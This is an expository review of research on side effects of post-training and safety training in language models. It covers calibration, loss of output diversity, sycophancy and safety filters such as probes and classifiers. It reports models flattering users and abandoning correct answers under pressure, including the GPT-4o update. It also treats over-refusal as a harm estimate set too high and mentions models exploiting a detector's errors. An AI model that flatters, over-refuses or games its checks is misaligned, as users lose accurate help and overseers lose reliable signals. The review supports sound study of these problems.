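An example from Kalai and Vempala shows how much the result depends on the measure. Suppose any model is changed to output the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise respond as before. It then states falsehoods less than 1% of the time, but its log-loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises, rises by at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats per document, which is small compared with the total for a long document. A good log-loss therefore doesn't force a model to state falsehoods in the way that calibration does. Log-loss corresponds to KL(reference, new), whereas post-training penalises KL(new, reference),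 which can be much larger. If the original model said "yay" once in a million times, KL(new, reference) is 13.6 nats.

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. This would change what developers reward without requiring them to accept more harmful outputs.

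### Separating safety training from the rest

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, suggest a more direct link between safety and calibration. A model that decides whether to refuse a request is in effect estimating the probability of harm, and they interpret over-refusal as an estimate that is too high. They regard it as an open question whether current alignment methods are fundamentally incompatible with calibration. Over-refusal can also result from a low refusal threshold, even if the model's estimates are perfectly calibrated. For example, if a model refuses whenever the probability of harm is above 0.1%, then among requests with a probability of 0.2% it refuses 499 harmless ones for every harmful one.

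The measurements above don't show whether safety training makes a model's confidence less reliable, because none of them varies safety training alone. The GPT-4 plots and the Gemma, Qwen and Llama results compare models before and after all the changes their developers made, and the DPO comparisons change the training method without holding the harmful-output rate fixed. A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one model on the same general data, vary only the safety data or the penalty on harmful outputs, and measure both the harmful-output rate and the calibration on harmless questions. If low targets themselves cause overconfidence, calibration error should keep growing as the harmful-output rate falls. If each copy changes only as much as its target requires, calibration error should hardly grow, because the size of that change hardly depends on the target.

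## Does it make outputs more alike?

Training a model to stop insulting people makes its outputs less varied, because there are many different insults, but that loss is intended. Lost variety is a side effect only if the acceptable outputs also become more alike, for example if a model asked for ten poems writes nearly the same poem ten times.

Removing a rare harm can account for only a small loss of variety. If 0.1% of responses are harmful, two random responses are both harmless 99.8% of the time. On a scale of difference in meaning from 0 (identical) to 1 (very different), filtering out the harmful responses can therefore lower the average distance between pairs by at most about 0.002.

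### How much variety post-training removes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured output variety in 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and contested questions. Olmo 3 is an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its developers published versions from every stage of training. The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt and compared the final answers, leaving out any reasoning before them.

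Two of the three training routes, Think and Instruct, use supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The third, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how each stage changed the average distance between answers, as a share of the base model's level:

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
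| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six models) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. Removing a harm that occurs in 0.1% of outputs could cause at most about a hundredth of either drop.

Much of the difference between Think and Instruct comes from the data. Think's supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two teacher models and reduced variety to 38% of the base level. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the resulting model and added about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, which raised variety back to 62%. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, but Instruct had more variety left at that point.

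Variety nevertheless ended near a third of the base level on both routes. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply variety falls, but not its final level. Because the two routes share their first stage, they are weak evidence for a general lower limit.

RL-Zero kept most of the base model's variety but improved the model much less than Instruct and Think did. On school maths problems, its versions got 50% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, while RL-Zero's stories won about half of their comparisons. These results don't show that reinforcement learning could match the other two routes without a similar loss of variety.

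On the story prompts, Think's vocabulary became more varied, but its 16 stories were equivalent to only 2.6 completely different ones, down from 6.9 for the base model. Counting distinct words would not have shown this loss. On contested questions from the PRISM dataset, both final models lost 78% of the variety in meaning.

The researchers also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and report that variety did not recover. In their figures, that holds for most tasks but not for summarising Reddit posts, where the average distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, winning 12.5% of comparisons with human-written ones, down from 38.2%, so the extra variety may come mostly from bad summaries.

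### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice, once among all answers and once among correct ones. Dividing the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss is a side effect. For the final Instruct model, their figures give:

| Task | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
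|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

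Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat lower shares in their text, 83% for IFEval and 57–64% for maths. They give 38% for MBPP, which is hard to reconcile with their table and may be the share due to removed errors.

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was among wrong programs. A separate comparison of program structure supports this. The average structural difference between two correct HumanEval programs was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct, while on MBPP it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct. The split between correct and wrong programs is approximate because it uses only problems that a model solved at least twice in 16 attempts, and the base model solved fewer, probably easier, problems that often.

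Losing variety among correct answers makes voting less effective. Voting is a common way to improve accuracy, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most frequent answer is used. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each got about 49% of algebra problems right on the first attempt. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 percentage points from voting, and the other gained 7. When a model's answers are more alike, disagreement among them is also a less useful sign of doubt.

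For a harm target, a harmless output corresponds to a correct answer. A developer could compare how varied harmless outputs are before and after safety training, and any drop in variety would by definition be a side effect.

### Narrowing at each token

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) measured how much post-training narrows a model's outputs using the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a model that always splits its probability evenly between two tokens has a branching factor of 2. Post-training typically cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five, and by up to ten at the start of a response.

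No single stage was always responsible. When OLMo-2, an earlier Olmo model, wrote stories, its branching factor fell as follows:

| Model | Fall at supervised fine-tuning | Fall at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

In a separate set of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training lowered it to 2.17 with DPO or 2.19 with PPO. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new responses from the model caused a smaller drop at this second stage.

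The drop from 4.05 to 2.35 is a loss of about 0.54 nats of entropy per token. Filtering out harmful responses that occur 0.1% of the time lowers entropy by about 0.008 nats over a whole response, if harmful responses are about as varied as harmless ones.

A few words can cause much of the narrowing. Yang had the base version of Llama-3-70B write answers and had a small post-trained model supply a word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. Evidently the base model could already continue in narrow ways, and a typical assistant's opening was enough to trigger them. Branching factor doesn't measure whether two differently worded responses mean the same thing, so it complements the distances in meaning.

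Supervised fine-tuning alone can make a model's outputs much less diverse, as the Olmo results show. In November 2022 a pseudonymous researcher, janus, reported on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer again and again to open questions. Janus attributed this "mode collapse" to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but a correction followed when it emerged that OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and highly rated model outputs.

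Karouzos and colleagues' comparison and Yang's both show that complete post-training recipes greatly reduce the variety of outputs. Neither separates safety data from the rest of post-training, so they don't show how much of the reduction comes from making harmful outputs rare.

### Why training can settle on one answer

For any two outputs $a$ and $b$, the exponential tilt, which is the optimum under a KL penalty, satisfies

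$$\frac{\pi_{\text{tilt}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{tilt}}(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}.$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue from this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the target distribution has a single peak. Even a perfect training method would then produce a model whose outputs vary little.

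Suppose a reference model gives one correct answer 9% of the time, a second correct answer 1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best model gives the first answer 90% of the time and the second 10%. Lowering $\beta$ further doesn't change this nine-to-one ratio, because the two answers have equal rewards.

Training removed only wrong answers here, because the second answer still makes up a tenth of the correct answers, as it did before. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they want every good answer to be likely. Training does reduce variety among good answers when their rewards differ even slightly. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.01, a $\beta$ of 0.1 moves them to about 52% and 48%. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, one becomes 22,000 times as likely as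 the other.

Their fix, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives good but unlikely answers a higher reward. It takes a good answer that the reference model already favours as an anchor, and adds

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{anchor})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

to the reward of another equally good answer $y$. In the example, the second answer gains $\beta \ln 9$, or 0.22, which makes the two answers equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

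MARA moves the model further from the reference, by 0.51 nats in the example. It would also be risky with an unreliable judge of harm. Rarer outputs get larger bonuses, so if the judge mistook a harmful output with a probability of one in a billion for a good one, that output could become as likely as the anchor. Training would first have to sample that output, which is unlikely, but less so if the bonus applies to a whole class of similar outputs.

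### When a lower target narrows harmless outputs

A fixed penalty $c$ for harm doesn't favour one harmless output over another, but real rewards also include helpfulness and style. Suppose two harmless answers start out equally likely, and their rewards differ by $g$. Since the reduction factor is $R = e^{c/\beta}$, the tilt makes the better answer

$$e^{g/\beta} = R^{\,g/c}$$

times as likely as the other. If $g$ is a tenth of $c$, the split between the two answers is 67/33 for a thousandfold reduction in harm, 80/20 for a millionfold reduction and 89/11 for a billionfold one.

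In this calculation, the developer reaches each lower target by weakening the KL penalty. Raising $c$ with $\beta$ fixed would reduce harm just as much without changing the split between the two harmless answers. A lower target therefore makes the harmless outputs more alike only if the developer's way of reaching it also strengthens every other preference in the reward.

Training may also make outputs less varied before it reaches the best possible model. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising average reward itself causes collapse, and the KL penalty only counteracts it. In the example with two correct answers, the average reinforcement learning step without a KL penalty raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the more common answer gains more. By the time a simple softmax model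 is right 99% of the time, the rarer answer's probability has fallen from 1% to 0.4%, and the ratio between the two has grown from 9 to about 240. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare good outcomes count for more. The squeezing effect is a related problem when training towards a low harmful rate.

Dymetman uses an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, to explain why a model that can't represent the filtered distribution may collapse even under a KL penalty. The example compares two models. The first is close to the filtered distribution but produces valid outputs only 93% of the time. The second does so 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. The second model scores higher when $\beta$ is below about 0.064.

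This incentive is very weak when harm is rare. With a starting rate of 0.1% and a penalty of $6.91\beta$, enough for a thousandfold cut, the reference model's expected penalty is only $0.001 \times 6.91\beta = 0.0069\beta$. A model more than 0.0069 nats away would therefore score worse than the reference model. If the reward concerns only harm, training that finds the best available model can't move further than that, even if the network can't represent the filtered distribution.

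### Collapse onto one side of a disagreement

Small differences in reward can come from small majorities. If 55% of people prefer one view and 45% the other, the usual method of fitting a reward model gives a reward gap of $\ln(55/45)$, or 0.20. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best model goes from giving each view half the time to giving the majority view 98% of the time.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested what happens when training consistently favours one reasonable view. They used everyday dilemmas with two defensible answers, such as a more individualist and a more collectivist one. The dilemmas covered six value dimensions, and for each dimension they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1.

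Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after only a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This default also spread to work and family dilemmas, which the researchers had left out of training, and to answers the models wrote in their own words.

The models then became harder to steer. When a prompt explicitly asked for the other side's answer, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer anyway. More training and a weaker KL penalty both made this worse. Steering also declined when the models answered in their own words, though it failed later than it did for multiple choice.

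A one-sided default matters less if users can still ask for another view. Dierking and colleagues found that in most cases where the model failed to give the requested view, it could no longer identify which answer matched it. In a small share, it recognised the answer but did not give it. Further training on the recognition task alone restored much of the model's lost ability to give requested views and left the default mostly unchanged. To fix the default itself, they let the developer specify how often each view should appear, then maximise reward while staying close to those proportions. In their tests, this raised reward on one value dimension and, on another, brought the balance of views closer to its target.

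These experiments tested no harmful views, so they don't show that safety training has this effect. But they suggest a risk if the safety data consistently favour one side of a legitimate dispute. A judge that labels the other side's views harmful would also hide their loss by counting it as a reduction in harmful outputs.

### Does never being wrong require leaving things out?

Separate theoretical work studies whether a model can learn to produce only valid text and still be able to produce all of it. In the basic set-up, the valid texts form an infinite set. The learner has a list of candidate sets but does not know which one is correct. It sees more and more examples of valid text and must generate new ones.

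Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any countable list of candidate languages, some algorithm eventually generates only new, valid text. But their algorithm loses breadth as it learns, leaving out more valid text to avoid mistakes. They asked whether any algorithm could avoid this loss. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that for most lists of candidates, no model in a large class can avoid it. That class includes models that predict one token at a time.

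Suppose, for example, that the valid texts are either all the positive whole numbers or all but one of them. If 7 hasn't appeared yet, it may be invalid or merely rare. A cautious learner could always withhold the smallest number it hasn't seen. If 7 is invalid, every smaller number eventually appears, and from then on the learner withholds 7 and makes no mistakes. But if every number is valid, the learner always withholds a valid one. A learner that stops withholding numbers will make a mistake if one of them is invalid.

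The loss in this example is a single number, but it can be larger for other lists. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every combination of error rate and breadth, some list of candidates allows exactly that combination and nothing stricter. It leaves open when a learner can gain breadth by accepting more errors.

Examples of invalid text remove the obstacle. In the number example, the learner can assume that every number is valid until it sees one labelled invalid, then exclude that one. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for any countable list, a learner given both valid and invalid examples can eventually produce all valid text and nothing else. They suggest that feedback in post-training could supply the invalid examples. A judge that labels harmful outputs does supply them, but the theorem assumes that the labels are correct and sets no limit on how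 many the learner may need.

The impossibility result also uses stricter definitions than a harm target does. Under its definitions, a model fails if it can produce any invalid text, however improbable. A standard language model therefore always fails, and the theorem doesn't cover a target of one in a million. Breadth is also all-or-nothing. A model that gives the same answer 98% of the time still has full breadth if every other valid answer has some tiny probability, so the theorem can't explain the losses measured in Olmo.

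## Does it make models flatter their users?

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a model agrees with it in 30% of its responses and corrects it in the rest. If 0.1% of the responses are harmful and a perfect filter removes them, the agreement rate will be between 29.93% and 30.03%, depending on how many of the harmful responses agreed with the user. Removing a rare harm by itself therefore has almost no effect on flattery. The usual explanation for flattery in trained models is that the reward gives higher scores to responses that agree with the user.

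### When a reward increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the exact condition under which a reward does this. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with a false belief in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The best model under a KL penalty is the exponential tilt, and its rate of agreement differs from the reference model's by

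$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tilt}}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\ e^{r/\beta}\big),$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones.

In the simplest case, all agreeing responses have one reward and all corrections have another, and $g$ is the reward for agreement minus the reward for correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{g/\beta}$. If agreement starts at 30% and has an advantage of 0.5, an optimisation strength ($1/\beta$) of 2 raises it to about 54%. If corrections have that advantage instead, agreement falls to 14%. The rise to 54% takes 0.12 nats, over a hundred times the change needed to remove a recognisable harm that occurs 0.1% of the time. With the same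 advantage and optimisation strength, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would rise only to 2.7%.

As with variety among harmless outputs, a harm target can make this worse if the developer reaches it by weakening the KL penalty instead of raising the penalty on harm. The table assumes that $g$ is a tenth of the penalty on harm:

| Reduction in the odds of harm | Agreement, if the reward favours agreeing | Agreement, if the reward favours correcting |
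|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Thousandfold | 46% | 18% |
| Millionfold | 63% | 10% |
| Billionfold | 77% | 5% |

The direction of the reward decides whether flattery grows, and the size of the shift decides how much.

Real rewards vary among agreeing responses and among corrections, so whether agreement rises or falls can also depend on $\beta$. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where every agreeing response scores 1 and most corrections score 0, but a few corrections score very highly. If 1% of corrections score 10, a $\beta$ of 5 raises agreement from 30% to 33%, while a $\beta$ of 1 cuts it to 0.5% because the model then produces mostly the high-scoring corrections. A few highly rewarded flattering responses would increase agreement instead. Best-of-N is similarly sensitive to the highest rewards.

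### How raters' preferences become a reward

Reward models are usually fitted to people's choices between two responses using the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the probability of choosing the first at $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the first response's reward minus the second's. If raters choose a response that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 62% of the time, for every such pair, the reward model learns to give agreement 0.5 more reward. The worked example uses the same difference, so a fairly mild bias among raters is enough to raise agreement from 30% to 54%.

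When the formula fits the raters' choices and there is plenty of data, the average reward advantage of agreement over correction equals the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative.

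The raters' bias can also fail to carry over to the fitted reward if no set of scores fits their choices. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07. They prove that a large enough bias still carries over. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is off by two percentage points on average, a bias above 0.22 is enough.

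Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found evidence of this preference in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). According to Shapira and colleagues, raters in that study were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. If shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, rewards should favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but this is still a conjecture.

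A later audit by researchers at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker and less consistent preference. It used a language model to score how far each response validated the user's claim. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred response was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, which is not sycophancy. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer's choice of dataset could therefore determine whether training makes a model more or less sycophantic.

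### Do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, on questions from collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. They added either a user's guess or a user's challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that supported the user's stance and 64 that put accuracy first. The responses that supported the user's stance had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar shares for all three reward models.

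They then ran best-of-N on a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. This matches the prediction, but the test was not very demanding because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning responses. A PPO-trained version of the Llama model was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one. The agreeing responses may also have had a more encouraging tone, so some of the reward gap could be a preference for style.

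### The smallest correction

A developer who can't remove the raters' bias can correct the reward. Among all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does, Shapira and colleagues look for the one closest to the trained model in KL divergence. The solution subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right\}.$$

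In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which cancels the advantage and brings agreement back from 54% to 30%. The penalty does not change the relative probabilities that training produced among corrections or among agreeing responses, so the model keeps whatever else it learned from the reward. If training would not have raised agreement, the penalty is zero.

Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty, because working out a separate one for every prompt would take too much computation. A single penalty stops agreement from rising on average, though not on each prompt. They didn't test it, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a score for agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues say nobody has yet measured whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

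The method needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. The method also keeps sycophancy at the reference model's level, which helps little if the reference model already flatters people.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began a roughly 24-hour process of restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

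The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A small shift in weights can reverse which response a combined reward favors. Suppose the main reward scores agreeing with the user 0.2 below correcting them, and user ratings score it 0.6 above. Correction is ahead by 0.04 when user ratings have 20% of the weight, but agreement is ahead by 0.04 when they have 30%.

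OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. This explanation is the company's early assessment and does not measure how much each change contributed. The company does not list a stricter limit on harmful outputs among the causes.

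### Which stage of training is responsible?

Open models with published versions from every stage, such as OLMo 3, allow a closer look. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three such models. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez test measures agreement with a user's stated opinions, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT covers advice, and counts responses that validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a questionable premise. Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

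| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
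| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On ELEPHANT, most of the increase had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The largest later rise, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which uses no human preferences.

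Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause. They acknowledge that it could still be an indirect cause, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also points out a problem with SycEval, which varies the timing and the strength of the user's objection together.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in the same OLMo 3 model. The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and challenged each answer with 11 different messages. The model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

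In half of the DPO data, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the rate at which the trained model gave in rose to 35%. When they swapped the labels to prefer the smaller model's responses, the rate fell to 0.6%. This is the most direct evidence that the direction of the training signal matters, because both runs used the same prompts, responses and method. Swapping the labels is not a remedy, because it also teaches a model to prefer the weaker model's answers.

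The data contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in. Safety data could have a similar hidden effect if one model writes the safe responses and another writes the unsafe ones. Sycophancy might then rise or fall depending on which model gives in more.

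The recipe also mattered for Tülu 3. Its official DPO stage slightly lowered the rate, but DPO on pairs from the two Qwen models more than doubled it.

Studies disagree partly because they use "sycophancy" for two different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families. Base models already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Giving up an answer after the user objected came mostly from post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave in more often than its base model at every level of certainty.

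Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim has enough influence to overcome the margin by which the model favors its original answer. Post-training increased that margin between twofold and twentyfold. A model can therefore look less sycophantic because it has become more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones, even though the user's claim influences it as much as before.

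### How sycophantic are recent models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured 14 commercial and open models on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, and counted only agreement that the facts or circumstances didn't justify. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. The rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so training a modern assistant doesn't have to make it highly sycophantic, although the test doesn't show which training choices made the difference.

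Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Models also agreed more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement than with users who seemed open to it. Without a profile, the average rates were 34% and 14%. The messages were deliberately difficult and the users were invented, so these figures don't estimate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

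### Warmth, refusal and harmlessness

Training a model for a pleasant trait such as warmth can also make it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models on responses rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors than the originals on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, and 11 points more when the user stated a false belief. The researchers also trained two models on the same conversations in a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the extra errors.

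The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a developer who tested only for harmful outputs would have missed the rise in sycophancy.

Kind-sounding instructions to an AI judge can also increase unjustified agreement with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some criteria rewarded agreement outright, and those for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers trained a small Llama model on 20 such values, and again on their opposites. After 1,000 steps, unjustified agreement averaged 39.9% with the values and 36.9% with their opposites, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 after ten steps. The researchers had picked these values because a judge was likely to confuse them with agreement. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some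 increased unjustified agreement and others reduced it.

*Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that sycophancy comes from pursuing helpfulness and harmlessness too far. The mechanism it describes mainly involves helpfulness, since a model can seem more helpful by assuming the user is right.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested the connection in the reverse direction by changing sycophancy and measuring refusal. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic responses. In some runs, they artificially activated an internal feature linked to sycophancy during training, so that the weights had to change less to fit those responses, and switched it off afterwards. In the largest model, this cut sycophancy by 62% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but refusals of harmful requests rose by only 2%. In the smallest model, refusals fell.

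Sycophancy and harmful responses were more closely connected when a harmful request came with added pressure to comply. In that case, ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic responses substantially weakened refusal, and the best version of the largest model recovered about 95% of the loss. Less sycophancy therefore went with fewer harmful responses under pressure, the opposite of the feared trade-off.

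None of these experiments varies harmlessness training alone and then measures sycophancy. The covariance condition suggests looking for an effect in the judge's mistakes. In the opening example, 70% of responses correct the user. If a judge misclassified a tenth of those corrections as insults, and training removed them, agreement would rise from 30% to 32%. If it misclassified half, agreement would reach 46%. A judge that counted agreement with false beliefs as harmful would lower agreement instead.

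## Can the change be confined to harmful outputs?

Overconfidence, uniformity and flattery all appear in outputs that no judge would call harmful. If a developer could act only where harm is likely, ordinary answers would stay the same. The simplest way to try this is to put a filter around the model and leave the model itself unchanged.

### Filters around the model

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares two kinds of filter. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the conversation, which adds computation and delay. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations the model has already computed, so it can score every token with almost no extra computation. Either filter can make a service unusable if its false alarms block too many conversations.

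Anthropic's filters target requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19, and increased computation by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor in which a probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The probe can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers this second check. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. It adds 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation did.

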